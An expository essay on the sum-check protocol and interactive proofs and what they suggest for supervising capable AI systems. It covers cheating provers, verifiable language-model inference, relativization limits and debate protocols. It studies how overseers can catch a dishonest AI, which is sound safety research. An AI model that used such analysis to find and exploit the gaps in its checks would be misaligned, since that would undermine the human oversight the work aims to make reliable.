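# The Sum-Check Protocol and What It Implies for Supervising AI

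## How can a weak verifier check a sum with exponentially many terms?

The sum-check protocol is a method for checking the value of an enormous sum without adding it up. It comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time, memory and communication a problem requires. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan announced it in 1990 and published the journal version, *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, in 1992. Software that checks outsourced computations now uses it. Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves cite it as evidence that a weak supervisor can check a strong system.

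Take a polynomial g in n variables, x₁ to xₙ. Setting each variable to 0 or 1 gives 2ⁿ possible inputs. A powerful party, the prover, claims to know the sum of g's values at all these inputs. A weak party, the verifier, does not trust the prover and can evaluate g only once. With 100 variables, the sum has about 10³⁰ terms, and a machine adding a billion terms per second would need about forty trillion years.

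Spot checks don't help, because a verifier who samples a million terms out of 10³⁰ almost certainly can't tell a sum in which exactly one term is 1 from a sum in which every term is 0. Splitting the sum in the obvious way doesn't help much either. The verifier could ask for two subtotals, one for x₁ = 0 and one for x₁ = 1, check that they add up to the claimed total, toss a coin to choose one, and repeat until one term is left. If the total is false, at least one subtotal is false. But the prover needs to lie about only one of them, and half the time the coin picks the other. The chance that the verifier is still following a false claim after 100 rounds is then only 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Lund and colleagues found a way to combine the two claims into one new claim that is almost certainly false if either of the original claims was.

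### Terms, and one fact about polynomials

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages after which the verifier, who may make random choices, accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The verifier must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, but the prover has no such limit. The exchange must be complete, meaning that a prover can get a true claim accepted, and sound, meaning that a false claim has at most a small probability of passing, whatever the prover does. The largest such probability is called the soundness error. Lund and colleagues required acceptance with probability at least 2/3 for true claims and at most 1/3 for false ones. These thresholds are a convention, since repeating the exchange reduces both kinds of error. In the sum-check protocol, an honest prover with a true claim always passes.

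All the arithmetic takes place in a finite field F, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The simplest example is arithmetic modulo a prime p, where one keeps only the remainder after dividing by p. Modulo 101, 105 equals 4 and −18 equals 83. |F| is the number of elements in the field.

The proof uses the fact that two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most d (no power higher than the d-th), agree on at most d points. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, and each point of agreement is a root of it. Every root a lets one divide out a factor (X − a), which can happen at most d times. This argument relies on working over a field. Modulo 8, which is not prime, X² − 1 has degree 2 but four roots (1, 3, 5 and 7).

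Two different low-degree polynomials over a large field differ at nearly every point. Evaluating both at one random point will therefore almost always tell them apart, whereas sampling terms of the original sum could not reliably reveal a difference.

### The protocol, round by round

Let d be the highest power to which any single variable occurs in g. The formulation below keeps track of a "current claim", as Wu does in *The sum-check protocol*, a set of course notes from Penn State. At the start the current claim C₀ is the prover's total. Round i then goes like this, with r₁ to rᵢ₋₁ standing for the random numbers from earlier rounds:

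1. The prover sends a polynomial hᵢ(X) in one variable. An honest prover computes it by putting r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁ in place of the first i − 1 variables of g, leaving the i-th free as X, and summing over all 0/1 settings of the rest.
2. The verifier checks that hᵢ has degree at most d and that hᵢ(0) + hᵢ(1) = Cᵢ₋₁. If either check fails, it rejects.
3. The verifier draws rᵢ at random from the whole field and sends it to the prover. The new current claim is Cᵢ = hᵢ(rᵢ).

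After round n, no variables remain. The verifier then computes g(r₁, …, rₙ) itself, which is the only time it evaluates g, and accepts if the result equals Cₙ.

The protocol is complete, meaning that an honest prover passes every check. The honest prover's hᵢ(0) and hᵢ(1) are the parts of the remaining sum in which the i-th variable is 0 and 1, respectively, so they add up to that sum.

### An example modulo 101

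A logical formula supplies a good test case. Take (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₃), and suppose the prover claims to know how many of the eight settings make it true. To turn this into a sum, one rewrites the formula as a polynomial that agrees with it on inputs of 0 (false) and 1 (true), a step that complexity theorists call arithmetization. NOT a becomes 1 − a. The conjunction a AND b becomes ab, and a OR b becomes a + b − ab. Applied piece by piece, these rules give

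g = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₃).

Each assignment that satisfies the formula adds 1 to the sum and every other assignment adds 0, so the sum is the number of satisfying assignments, which here is 4.

The honest first message is 2 + X − X². It equals 2 at both 0 and 1, and these values add up to the claimed total of 4. Suppose the verifier draws 5. The polynomial gives −18 there, or 83 modulo 101, and 83 becomes the new claim. This is the sum of g over the settings of x₂ and x₃ with x₁ set to 5. Setting x₁ to 5 has no logical meaning, so the sum no longer counts anything, but the arithmetic is still valid. If the next random draws are 10 and 7, the successive claims are 4, 83, 4 and 26. The verifier then computes g(5, 10, 7) = (−35)(31) = −1085, which is 26 modulo 101, and accepts because this matches the last claim.

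Now suppose the prover claims the sum is 5. The honest polynomial would fail the check immediately, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover sends 2 + 2X − X² instead. This passes, because its values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 3. But at the verifier's random point 5, it gives 88 while the honest polynomial gives 83, so the prover must now defend another false claim. The table shows both provers' runs to the end, with one possible choice for the cheating prover's later messages.

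| Round | Random choice | Honest message | True claim | Cheating message | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 4 | – | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 2 + X − X² | 83 | 2 + 2X − X² | 88 |
| 2 | 10 | 86 + 12X | 4 | 86 + 17X | 54 |
| 3 | 7 | 39 + 27X | 26 | 39 + 77X | 73 |

The cheating prover passes the sum check in every round but fails at the end, because g(5, 10, 7) is 26, not 73. The difference between the claimed and true values starts at 1, then becomes 5, 50, and 47. With these messages, it would become 0 only if the verifier happened to draw 0.

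A prover can also fail when its claim is true. MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) give an example modulo 7 in which the total is correct and the first message is honest, but the prover then sends 4X instead of 5 + X. Both polynomials pass the sum check, but they differ at the random point 3, where 4X equals 5 and 5 + X equals 1, so the verifier rejects.

### The error bound

The general argument follows the cheat in the table. Suppose the current claim is false at the start of some round. If the prover sent the honest polynomial, its values at 0 and 1 would add up to the true sum and fail the check. To survive, the prover must send a different polynomial, also of degree at most d. The two agree on at most d points of the field, so a random rᵢ lands on a point of agreement with probability at most d/|F|. Otherwise the new claim is false too, and the same reasoning applies to the next round.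 A claim that is still false after round n meets the true value of g and fails with certainty. A false total can therefore pass only if the verifier hits a point of agreement in at least one of n rounds, and the probability of that is at most

nd/|F|.

For the small example, this bound is 6/101, about 6 per cent. Kim (2026), in *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core*, tightens it a little by adding up the degrees of the individual variables instead of using the largest degree for every round. In the example, x₁ has degree 2 and the others have degree 1, so the error is at most 4/101.

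In *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024) also proved the theorem's completeness claim and error bound in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows. They were motivated by mistakes in the design and analysis of related proof systems that had already reached deployed software. Their version of the bound is looser because it uses the total degree of g, though they note that the largest degree in any one variable would suffice.

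The verifier must draw rᵢ after the prover has committed to hᵢ. Suppose the prover who falsely claims that the sum is 5 knew in advance that the first random choice would also be 5. It could send 25 + 57X − X². The values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 81, which add up to 106, or 5 modulo 101, so the check passes. At 5 the polynomial gives 83, the true value, so the prover can answer honestly from there on and the verifier will accept the false sum. For the same reason, the prover cannot be allowed to write out the whole proof beforehand using random numbers it already knows. Kim spells out that the bound still holds when each message depends on every random choice made so far.

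The verifier must also check the polynomial's degree. Without this check, the prover could send 3 + X − X² − X¹⁰⁰. Modulo 101, the hundredth power of every number except 0 is 1, so this polynomial equals the honest one at 100 of the 101 points. At 0 it is higher by 1, which raises the sum to 5. A prover who sent this polynomial would escape in the first round with probability 100/101.

### Scale

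Practical uses need a field much larger than 101 elements. With 100 variables, degree 3 and a field of 2⁶¹ − 1 elements (a prime, about 2.3 × 10¹⁸), the soundness error is at most 300/(2⁶¹ − 1), or about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The prover sends four numbers per round and the verifier sends one, so checking a sum of about 10³⁰ terms takes about four kilobytes of communication. If the total is a count, arithmetic modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 determines only its remainder, and a count over 100 variables can be far larger than the modulus. Lund and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by choosing a prime larger than any value their total could take. A larger prime makes the numbers longer but also reduces the soundness error.

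The argument holds however much computing power the prover has. The prover may know everything about g and may have worked out the best possible lie for every round, but it doesn't know the verifier's next random number. Unlike most cryptography, the proof doesn't assume that some problem is hard to solve, so giving the prover a faster computer or a cleverer algorithm doesn't change the bound. The proof does require that the prover can't predict the verifier's random choices.

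AI systems have recently acted as the prover in this protocol. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which an AI agent has ten minutes to compute a sum of at least 2²⁸⁸ terms and prove the result to a verifier program. Each sum has a hidden structure that makes it tractable if the prover finds it. The field again has 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, and there are at most 400 rounds with degree at most five, so the error stays below 2⁻⁵⁰. The verifier has no answer key for these sums and relies entirely on the algebraic checks. The best agent succeeded in 24 of the 40 interactive cases, which cover six protocols including sum-check. The failures don't count against soundness. Completeness guarantees only that some prover can succeed with a true claim, and a particular agent may lack the skill or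 run out of time.

### The final evaluation

A cheating prover can always pass every check before the last one, whatever total it claims, as the one in the table did. The last check is the only one that compares the prover's messages with the actual polynomial, by evaluating g at (r₁, …, rₙ).

This step takes little computation for a logical formula. The verifier has the formula and evaluates its arithmetized version gate by gate, which takes about as many operations as the formula has gates. Evaluating it at 5, 10 and 7 takes about as many operations as evaluating it at 0, 1 and 1.

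Sometimes no single party can evaluate g alone. In Jauregui and Miyamoto (2026), *Distributed Statistical Zero-Knowledge Proofs via Sumcheck*, the verifier is a network of computers, each with access only to its own part of the network. Typically, each computer evaluates its own piece of the polynomial, and the network combines the pieces along a tree of connections. Evaluation is harder when g depends on data the verifier does not have. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving that a language model went through the training its developer claims, builds g from tables held by the prover. The verifier cannot evaluate this polynomial unaided, so the protocol ends with claims about the value of a table at a random point, which another method has to check.

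The verifier needs the formula's value at a random point of the field, where the inputs are numbers like 5, 10 and 7. Being able to check whether any given setting of 0s and 1s satisfies the formula is not enough. A formula has values at these other points because we can rewrite it as a polynomial. A black box that answers only yes-or-no questions doesn't provide them, and neither does human judgement when theorists model it as such a box.

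## How much can the protocol verify, and what does the prover pay?

In 1989 most complexity theorists believed that interactive proofs reached little further than NP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have short written proofs. *E-mail and the unexpected power of interaction*, Babai's half-fictional account from 1990, illustrates what NP leaves out with a king who wants to seat 150 quarrelsome knights at a round table so that all neighbours get along. If such a seating exists, someone can write it down and anyone can check it. If none exists, no known method gives a short written proof of that for every possible set of quarrels. Claims that no solution exists make up the class co-NP. Babai and other theorists doubted that interaction would help with the hard claims in this class, and Fortnow and Sipser had constructed an artificial setting in which it doesn't.

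The results that overturned this view spread by e-mail within a few weeks. On 27 November 1989 Nisan announced that several provers who cannot communicate with each other can convince a verifier of the value of a permanent, a quantity that is very hard to compute. Fortnow kept asking whether one prover would be enough. By 11 December the answer was yes, and two days later Fortnow mailed the protocol to about three dozen people. Many of them saw what to try next, and Babai thought there might be more than a dozen competitors. Shamir won on 26 December with an e-mail whose subject line was "IP=PSPACE". On 17 January 1990 another manuscript showed that two separated provers can extend this to problems whose written proofs may be exponentially long.

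### Verifying a permanent

The permanent of an N × N matrix is the sum of N! products, one for each way of choosing an entry from every row so that no two share a column. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on some of the products. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but nobody knows a fast method for permanents. If the rows stand for people, the columns stand for jobs, and each entry is 1 when the person can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent counts the ways to give everyone a different job they can do.

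In the protocol of Lund and colleagues, the verifier keeps a list of claims, each pairing a matrix with a claimed value for its permanent. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p between N! and 2·N!, so p is larger than the permanent of any N × N matrix of 0s and 1s.

The list starts with a single claim, that the original matrix has permanent q. The Expand step replaces a claim about an r × r matrix with r claims about smaller ones. Let Bᵢ be the matrix left after deleting the first row and the i-th column. The permanent of the r × r matrix is the sum of the permanents of the Bᵢ, each multiplied by the i-th entry of the first row. The verifier asks the prover for all r of these permanents and checks that the weighted sum equals q. If q is wrong and the check passes, at least one of the new claims is false.

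Repeating this step alone would produce N! claims, so the verifier merges them as it goes. In the Shrink step, it takes two claims, that C has permanent c and that D has permanent d, and forms the line of matrices C + x(D − C), which passes through C at x = 0 and D at x = 1. Every entry is linear in x, so the permanent along the line is a polynomial f(x) of degree at most r. The prover sends a polynomial g that it claims is f, and the verifier checks that g(0) = c and g(1) = d. The verifier then draws a random number a and replaces both claims with one, that the matrix C + a(D − C) has permanent g(a). If either c or d was wrong, g can't be f, so, as in sum-check, the new claim is false except with probability at most r/p.

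For example, let C have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), and D the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Both have permanent 1. The matrix at x has the rows (1, x) and (1 − x, 1), so f(x) = 1 + x − x². A prover who falsely claims that D has permanent 2 could send 1 + 2x − x², which passes both checks. At a = 5 this polynomial gives −14, while the true permanent is −19. The verifier doesn't need to know which of the two original claims was false.

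After N − 1 Expand steps and N(N − 1)/2 Shrink steps, one claim about a 1 × 1 matrix remains, and the verifier can read off its permanent. There are fewer than N² steps in total, each with an error probability of at most N/p, so the verifier accepts a false claim with probability below N³/p. For N = 20, this is less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The sum-check protocol needs no line between matrices, because its two subtotals are already the values of one polynomial at 0 and 1.

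### From counting to PSPACE

Valiant had proved that the permanent of 0-1 matrices is complete for #P, the class of counting problems such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. Every problem in the class can therefore be translated into computing a permanent, and the prover can show that no solution exists by proving that the count is zero. The translation can produce a very large matrix. In Babai's story, the seating of 150 knights becomes a matrix with 103,680,300 rows. Babai and Fortnow, and independently Shamir, soon made the translation unnecessary by turning the formula itself into a polynomial.

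The protocol can also verify answers to problems in the polynomial hierarchy, which have a fixed number of alternations between "there exists" and "for all", such as whether there is a plan that works against every possible response. Toda had shown that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve any problem in the hierarchy if it can look up the answers to #P counting problems. The verifier can run that algorithm, ask the prover for each count, and check each answer with the protocol.

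PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Its standard complete problem is to decide whether a formula is true when "for all" or "there exists" governs each variable, and the number of alternations between the two can grow with the input. Shamir turned these phrases into arithmetic. If P is a polynomial that agrees with the formula on 0 and 1, "there exists x" becomes the sum P(0) + P(1), and "for all x" becomes the product P(0)·P(1). Applying these rules from the innermost variable outwards gives a number that is zero if the statement is false and positive if it is true. The prover and verifier then proceed much as in sum-check, except that the verifier checks a product instead of a sum for each "for all".

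However, a product doubles the degree in every variable that is still free. If P(x, y) has degree 1 in x, then P(x, 0)·P(x, 1) has degree 2. After 100 such steps the degree could be 2¹⁰⁰, and the prover's polynomial would be too long for the verifier to read. Shamir solved this by rewriting the formula first. After each "for all", he introduced new copies of the earlier variables and required every copy to equal its original. The equality x = y becomes the polynomial xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). No variable then passes through more than two "for all" steps, so the degrees stay low. The formula grows at most to the square of its original length.

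Shen later found a more direct method. The truth of the formula depends only on the values at 0 and 1, so Shen's method replaces P(x) with (1 − x)P(0) + xP(1), which has the same values at 0 and 1 but degree 1. This turns x² into x, for example. Each replacement adds a round to the protocol. If the current claim is that the new polynomial equals C at r, the prover sends the old polynomial h, and the verifier checks that (1 − r)h(0) + rh(1) = C. The verifier then draws a fresh random point and continues with the value of h at that point.

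The final number can have exponentially many digits, so the prover also names a prime of manageable size that doesn't divide it, and both parties calculate modulo that prime. If the statement is false, the number is zero modulo every prime, so the prover gains no advantage from choosing the prime.

Interactive proofs with a single prover cannot verify anything beyond PSPACE. A machine with polynomial memory can compute the best chance that any prover has of getting a given input accepted. It goes through all possible exchanges one at a time, averaging over the verifier's random choices and taking the best option wherever the prover sends a message. There are exponentially many exchanges, but each is only polynomially long, and the machine can reuse its memory for the next. The result is at least 2/3 for a true claim and at most 1/3 for a false one, so the machine can tell them apart. (This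 calculation lets the prover see the verifier's random choices. Goldwasser and Sipser had shown that hiding them adds no power.) IP therefore lies inside PSPACE, which theorists knew before 1989, and Shamir's theorem shows that the two classes are equal.

### The cost of being an honest prover

The theorem sets no limit on an honest prover's work, and the original construction requires an enormous amount. *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that proving a computation that uses S bits of memory takes the prover 2^Ω(S log S) steps, meaning at least 2 to the power of some constant times S log S. A machine with S bits of memory has only about 2^S possible states, so it must halt or repeat itself within about 2^S steps. For large S, the proof therefore takes more steps than the longest computation such a machine can finish, even if the computation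 being proved took only a second. The protocol is still sound, but it is of little use to a supervisor when true claims take too long to prove.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum therefore asked for doubly-efficient interactive proofs. If the computation takes time T, the honest prover must run in time at most polynomial in T, and the verifier in time far below T. In 2008 they published a protocol, known as GKR after their initials, for computations written as circuits. A circuit is a network of addition and multiplication gates, arranged here in D layers. The lowest layer reads the input, and each layer above it reads the values of the one below.

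For each layer i there is a polynomial Vᵢ that gives the value on every wire when one enters the wire's label in binary. If the layer contains only multiplication gates,

Vᵢ(z) = Σ mulᵢ(z, x, y) · Vᵢ₊₁(x) · Vᵢ₊₁(y),

where the sum runs over all pairs of wires x and y in the layer below. The polynomial mulᵢ describes the wiring. It is 1 if gate z multiplies wires x and y, and 0 otherwise. Addition gates contribute a similar term. With about a million wires per layer the sum has about 10¹² terms, and sum-check handles it in 40 rounds.

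At the end of those rounds, the verifier has to evaluate the summed polynomial at a random point. It can compute the wiring part from the circuit's description, but it also needs Vᵢ₊₁ at two random points, and it doesn't know that layer's values. It asks the prover for both numbers, combines the two claims into one using another random number, and runs sum-check again one layer down. At the input layer, the verifier already has the values, so it can do the last evaluation itself.

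The verifier's time is about D · polylog(T) plus roughly the input length, where polylog(T) means a fixed power of log T. This assumes that the wiring is regular enough to evaluate without reading the whole circuit. Kim's error bound, derived for a version that also allows gates computing cubes, is about 2⁻¹¹⁰ for 100 layers of 2²⁰ wires and a field of about 2¹²⁴ elements. The main limit on the verifier's savings is the depth D. The verifier saves nearly all the work if a trillion operations fit into a hundred layers, but saves nothing if each operation depends on the one before it, because D is then close to T.

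For long sequential computations, the prover can send snapshots of the machine's memory at regular intervals, which splits one long claim into many short ones. Checking them all would take the verifier too long, and if only one is false, a random sample will probably miss it. Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum solved this problem in 2016 for polynomial-memory computations that run in time n^((log n)^δ), where n is the input length and δ is a small constant. Berger, Goyal, Hong and Kalai extended the result in 2025 to running times of n^O(√(log n / log log n)).

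Chen and colleagues reached n^O(log n) in June 2026, with a verifier that still runs in polynomial time. They place the snapshots in a table with one row per claim, and the prover commits to the table by sending checksums. If every table that fits the checksums differs from the correct one in many rows, testing a few rows is likely to expose the prover. Otherwise, the checksums fit exactly one table close to the correct one, and that table must contain a false step. A recursive check of the shorter claims then adds a condition that this table almost certainly violates. In both cases, any table that satisfies all the conditions differs from the correct one in many rows, so a single lie leads to many errors, which sampling can detect. The verifier continues with the few sampled rows.

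In general, Chen and colleagues' verifier needs time polynomial in S and 2^√(log T). For T = 10³⁰, 2^√(log T) is only about 1,000. For T = 2ⁿ it is 2^√n, which is not polynomial in n. Doubly-efficient proofs therefore remain out of reach for computations this long, even when they use little memory. The earlier methods stall at n^O(log n), because going further would require proving many statements together with barely more communication than one statement takes. Chen and colleagues think their direct construction is a better starting point, but they don't have the full theorem either.

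### Proofs of neural-network computation

The protocol suits neural networks well because they are wide and shallow, and most of their computation is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a sum of products. Proving a matrix product with sum-check takes the prover fewer operations than computing it with the standard algorithm.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that lets a provider prove that a particular language model generated exactly the reply a customer received for a given prompt. Customers of a hosted model normally can't tell whether the provider has substituted a cheaper one. With Sable, the provider first commits to the model's weights through a short fingerprint. The proof then works backwards from the network's output to its input, using sum-check for matrix products and table lookups for functions such as exponentials.

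Solberg had to replace the model with an integer version in which every rounding is fixed, because ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can depend on how the hardware orders the operations. All intermediate values also have to stay below the 31-bit prime that Sable uses, since otherwise a wrong result could pass by being correct modulo the prime. The integer version is somewhat less accurate. On a standard text collection, its most likely next token (word-piece) matches that of the original Qwen2.5-32B model at 86.3 per cent of positions.

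Solberg measured these costs for that model, which has 32.5 billion parameters, on one graphics processor:

| Workload | Proving time | Multiple of inference time | Proof size | Verification on one CPU core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 50 | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s |
| Four sequences of 4,096 tokens | 253.1 s | 45 | 239.0 MiB | 26.8 s |
| One sequence of 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 41 | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s |

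Proving the shortest workload costs about 6.4 cents. The multiples compare proving with Solberg's own integer engine, and the factor is about 90 against a faster standard setup. Verification takes longer than the 1.86 seconds the graphics processor needs to run the model, but the verifier doesn't need that hardware or a copy of the weights.

Most of the prover's effort goes into bookkeeping around the sums. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that the prover must account for every intermediate value, commit to all this data and move it in and out of memory, using a kind of arithmetic that AI chips were not built for. The overhead is greater for training than for inference. They cite a system that needs two to four minutes to prove a single fine-tuning step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

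To avoid a live exchange, Sable computes the verifier's "random" numbers by hashing the messages sent so far. A cheating prover can try different messages until the hash is favourable, so soundness, unlike in the original protocol, depends on how much the prover can compute and on the quality of the hash function. Solberg bounds the probability of success by about 2⁻¹⁰³ for each hash the prover tries. The proofs also leak information about the model's weights. About 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them, so Sable is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

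Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system for the same purpose, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. According to Solberg's comparison, FlashProve hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters, but each of its proofs covers one token by default, while Sable's covers the whole reply.

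### What the proof certifies

Systems this complicated can contain mistakes that the theorems don't cover, which is one reason to have a computer check the proofs. Kim used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check the central error bound for GKR's chain of layers. AI systems wrote the Isabelle code and drafted the paper under Kim's direction. Some steps have only ordinary written proofs, including the one that connects the checked bound to the polynomial the verifier evaluates. Kim also reports that a separate library, complexitylib, contains a proof in the Lean proof assistant of GKR's completeness and soundness for circuits with addition and multiplication gates.

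By GKR's soundness theorem, a false claim about the output of a given circuit on a given input will almost certainly be rejected. The theorem doesn't cover whether the circuit computes what its designers intended, a question Kim had to answer separately for circuits that check database updates. If the designers omit a necessary check, a prover can get an invalid update accepted with probability 1 even though the protocol works correctly.

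For a language model, a valid Sable proof likewise means that the committed weights and the stated prompt produce the given reply under the published integer arithmetic. The proof is valid even if the reply is false or harmful.

An auditor can ask a developer to prove a model's score on a set of test texts, not just a single reply. In *zkLLMPoT*, the auditor chooses the texts after the developer has committed to a trained model, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The estimated proving time, added up from measurements of the separate operations, is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. The score can measure how readily the model refuses harmful requests, but it covers only the chosen texts, and *zkLLMPoT* warns against reading it as a general guarantee of safety. To prove with these methods that a model behaves well, someone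 would first have to define good behaviour as a computation.

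## Why does the protocol fail with human judges, and what does debate put in its place?

Checking an AI system's work often involves steps that nobody can write as a formula, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. Complexity theorists can still reason about such a step by treating the person who makes the decision as an oracle, a black box that takes a string of 0s and 1s and returns yes or no in a single step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models human judgement, search results and sensor readings this way. A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party can question the same oracle, whatever the oracle's answers are. IP = PSPACE does not relativize, because it is false for some oracles.

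### The question nobody can ask

The protocol fails at the final evaluation, where the verifier needs the computation's value at random field elements. For example, suppose an oracle takes two input bits and answers yes when exactly one of them is 1. The simplest polynomial that agrees with it is x + y − 2xy, which at (5, 10) equals −85, or 16 modulo 101. Finding this polynomial requires all four of the oracle's answers. If the answer at (1, 1) were yes instead of no, the polynomial would be x + y − xy, which at (5, 10) equals 66 modulo 101.

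For questions 100 bits long, the value at a random point depends in the same way on 2¹⁰⁰ answers. A human expert can answer any one of these questions, but a random point such as (5, 10, …) isn't a question the expert could read. The verifier could ask the prover for the value, but would then have nothing to check it against. The problem would remain even if the expert were always right.

### What the oracle results prove

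The artificial setting in which interaction doesn't help with co-NP was an oracle of this kind. Fortnow recounts in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that he and Sipser constructed it in 1986 and conjectured that interaction doesn't help without an oracle either. He later helped disprove that conjecture. The oracle result still stands because, according to Fortnow, the 1989 proof uses algebraic properties that an arbitrary oracle lacks.

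*The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed that the theorem fails for almost every oracle, not just a contrived one. If a coin toss decides each of the oracle's answers, IP differs from PSPACE with probability 1. The test question is whether the oracle answers yes to an odd number of the 2ⁿ strings of length n. A machine with little memory can go through all the strings and track whether the count of yes answers so far is odd, but a verifier can ask about only polynomially many strings. With n = 100 and a million questions, the average chance that the verifier asks about a given string is around 10⁻²⁴.

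If the oracle's answer is flipped at a string the verifier almost never queries, the correct verdict changes from odd to even. The prover can use the same strategy as before, and the verifier can detect the change only if it queries that string. Its probability of accepting therefore barely changes, although it should fall from above 2/3 to below 1/3. Chang and colleagues used a similar argument to show that, for almost every oracle, even co-NP contains problems with no interactive proof.

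Fortnow warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary computation from random oracles, and human judgement isn't random. The results rule out a single-prover method that works for every possible judge, but they leave open one that exploits some known regularity in how people judge.

In *Algebrization* (2008), Aaronson and Wigderson showed that the theorem still holds if the verifier can also query a low-degree extension of the oracle, a polynomial that agrees with the oracle on 0s and 1s and has a value everywhere else in the field. The protocol then works as before, because the verifier can look up the missing values in the last step. This is a lot to ask of a person, as an observation by Juma, Kabanets, Rackoff and Shpilka that Aaronson and Wigderson mention shows. If the extension has degree 1 in each of its n variables, its value at (½, …, ½), multiplied by 2ⁿ, is the number of inputs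 with the answer yes. In the two-bit example this gives 4 · ½ = 2, the correct count. An expert who could answer at (½, …, ½) would reveal, in one reply, how many of 2¹⁰⁰ questions they would answer with yes.

In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute drew a rule from these results, that an interactive-proof theorem must relativize to be relevant to AI safety. They called it a heuristic, partly because they had no exact definition of a non-relativizing result. They would welcome a counterexample, since techniques that don't relativize are often stronger. The rule is meant for verifiers as messy as people, so it doesn't count against systems like Sable, whose verifier knows the whole circuit. A protocol that satisfies the rule can still be useless, because an oracle shared by all parties represents human intuition but not the limits of what the AI systems can work out.

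### Two provers instead of one

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both answer a question, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner.

For its theoretical analysis, "AI Safety via Debate" replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H. If Alice makes one statement x and H checks it, the game can decide claims of the form "there exists an x that H accepts", which make up the class NP. If Bob may reply with y, the game can decide claims of the form "there exists an x such that, for all y, H accepts". Each further turn adds another alternation between "there exists" and "for all". With polynomially many turns, the game can decide whether quantified formulas of this kind are true, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. Alice chooses the values governed by "there exists",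 Bob chooses those governed by "for all", and Alice has a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true.

Shamir turned "there exists" and "for all" into sums and products, which forced the verifier to work with numbers other than 0 and 1. In a debate, the players fill in the variables with ordinary strings, and H runs only on those strings. If H consults an oracle, it asks only questions the oracle can answer, so the argument relativizes.

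Irving and colleagues describe these complexity results as "analogies only", since they don't expect trainable systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The proposal depends on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they regard as an empirical question. Their evidence was a small experiment in which two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent.

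### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues illustrate the method by counting the primes up to some limit. Between 1 and 16 there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice claims there are seven. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and the two numbers must add up to her total, so at least one of them is false. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and so on.

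| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | Alice's split | True split | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice is committed to the claim that 15 is prime. Until now the judge has only added small numbers. The judge then checks Alice's claim and finds that 15 is 3 × 5. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the same debate takes 100 halvings and ends with a single primality test.

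Irving and colleagues don't compare this game with sum-check, but the difference follows from the rules. In debate, Bob chooses which subtotal to pursue, so he has to know where the lie is. Nobody has to know this in sum-check, because it merges the two subtotals at a random field element. Choosing a subtotal by coin toss requires neither an opponent nor a polynomial. Chang and colleagues showed that this can be done with any oracle, but in the prime example the judge would reach 15 only once in 16 attempts.

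Debate thus gives up the algebra, and with it the need for field values, but it now depends on Bob.

### How much work debate requires

Bob could name the false half because he knew the true counts. The best method Irving and colleagues cite for computing such counts takes about 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit limits. Their theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed that assumption for the honest side in 2023. If a computation takes T steps, some of which may be questions to the oracle, their honest debater needs at most a constant multiple of T log T steps. The judge needs a constant number of human judgements, however large T is. The honest debater wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power.

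In the simplest debate protocol, Alice writes out every step of the computation, including her predictions of what a human would say wherever the instructions call for human judgement. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge decides the debate by checking that step, which takes at most one human judgement. In this version, the judge can also cross-examine the debaters by questioning fresh copies of them that haven't seen the rest of the debate.

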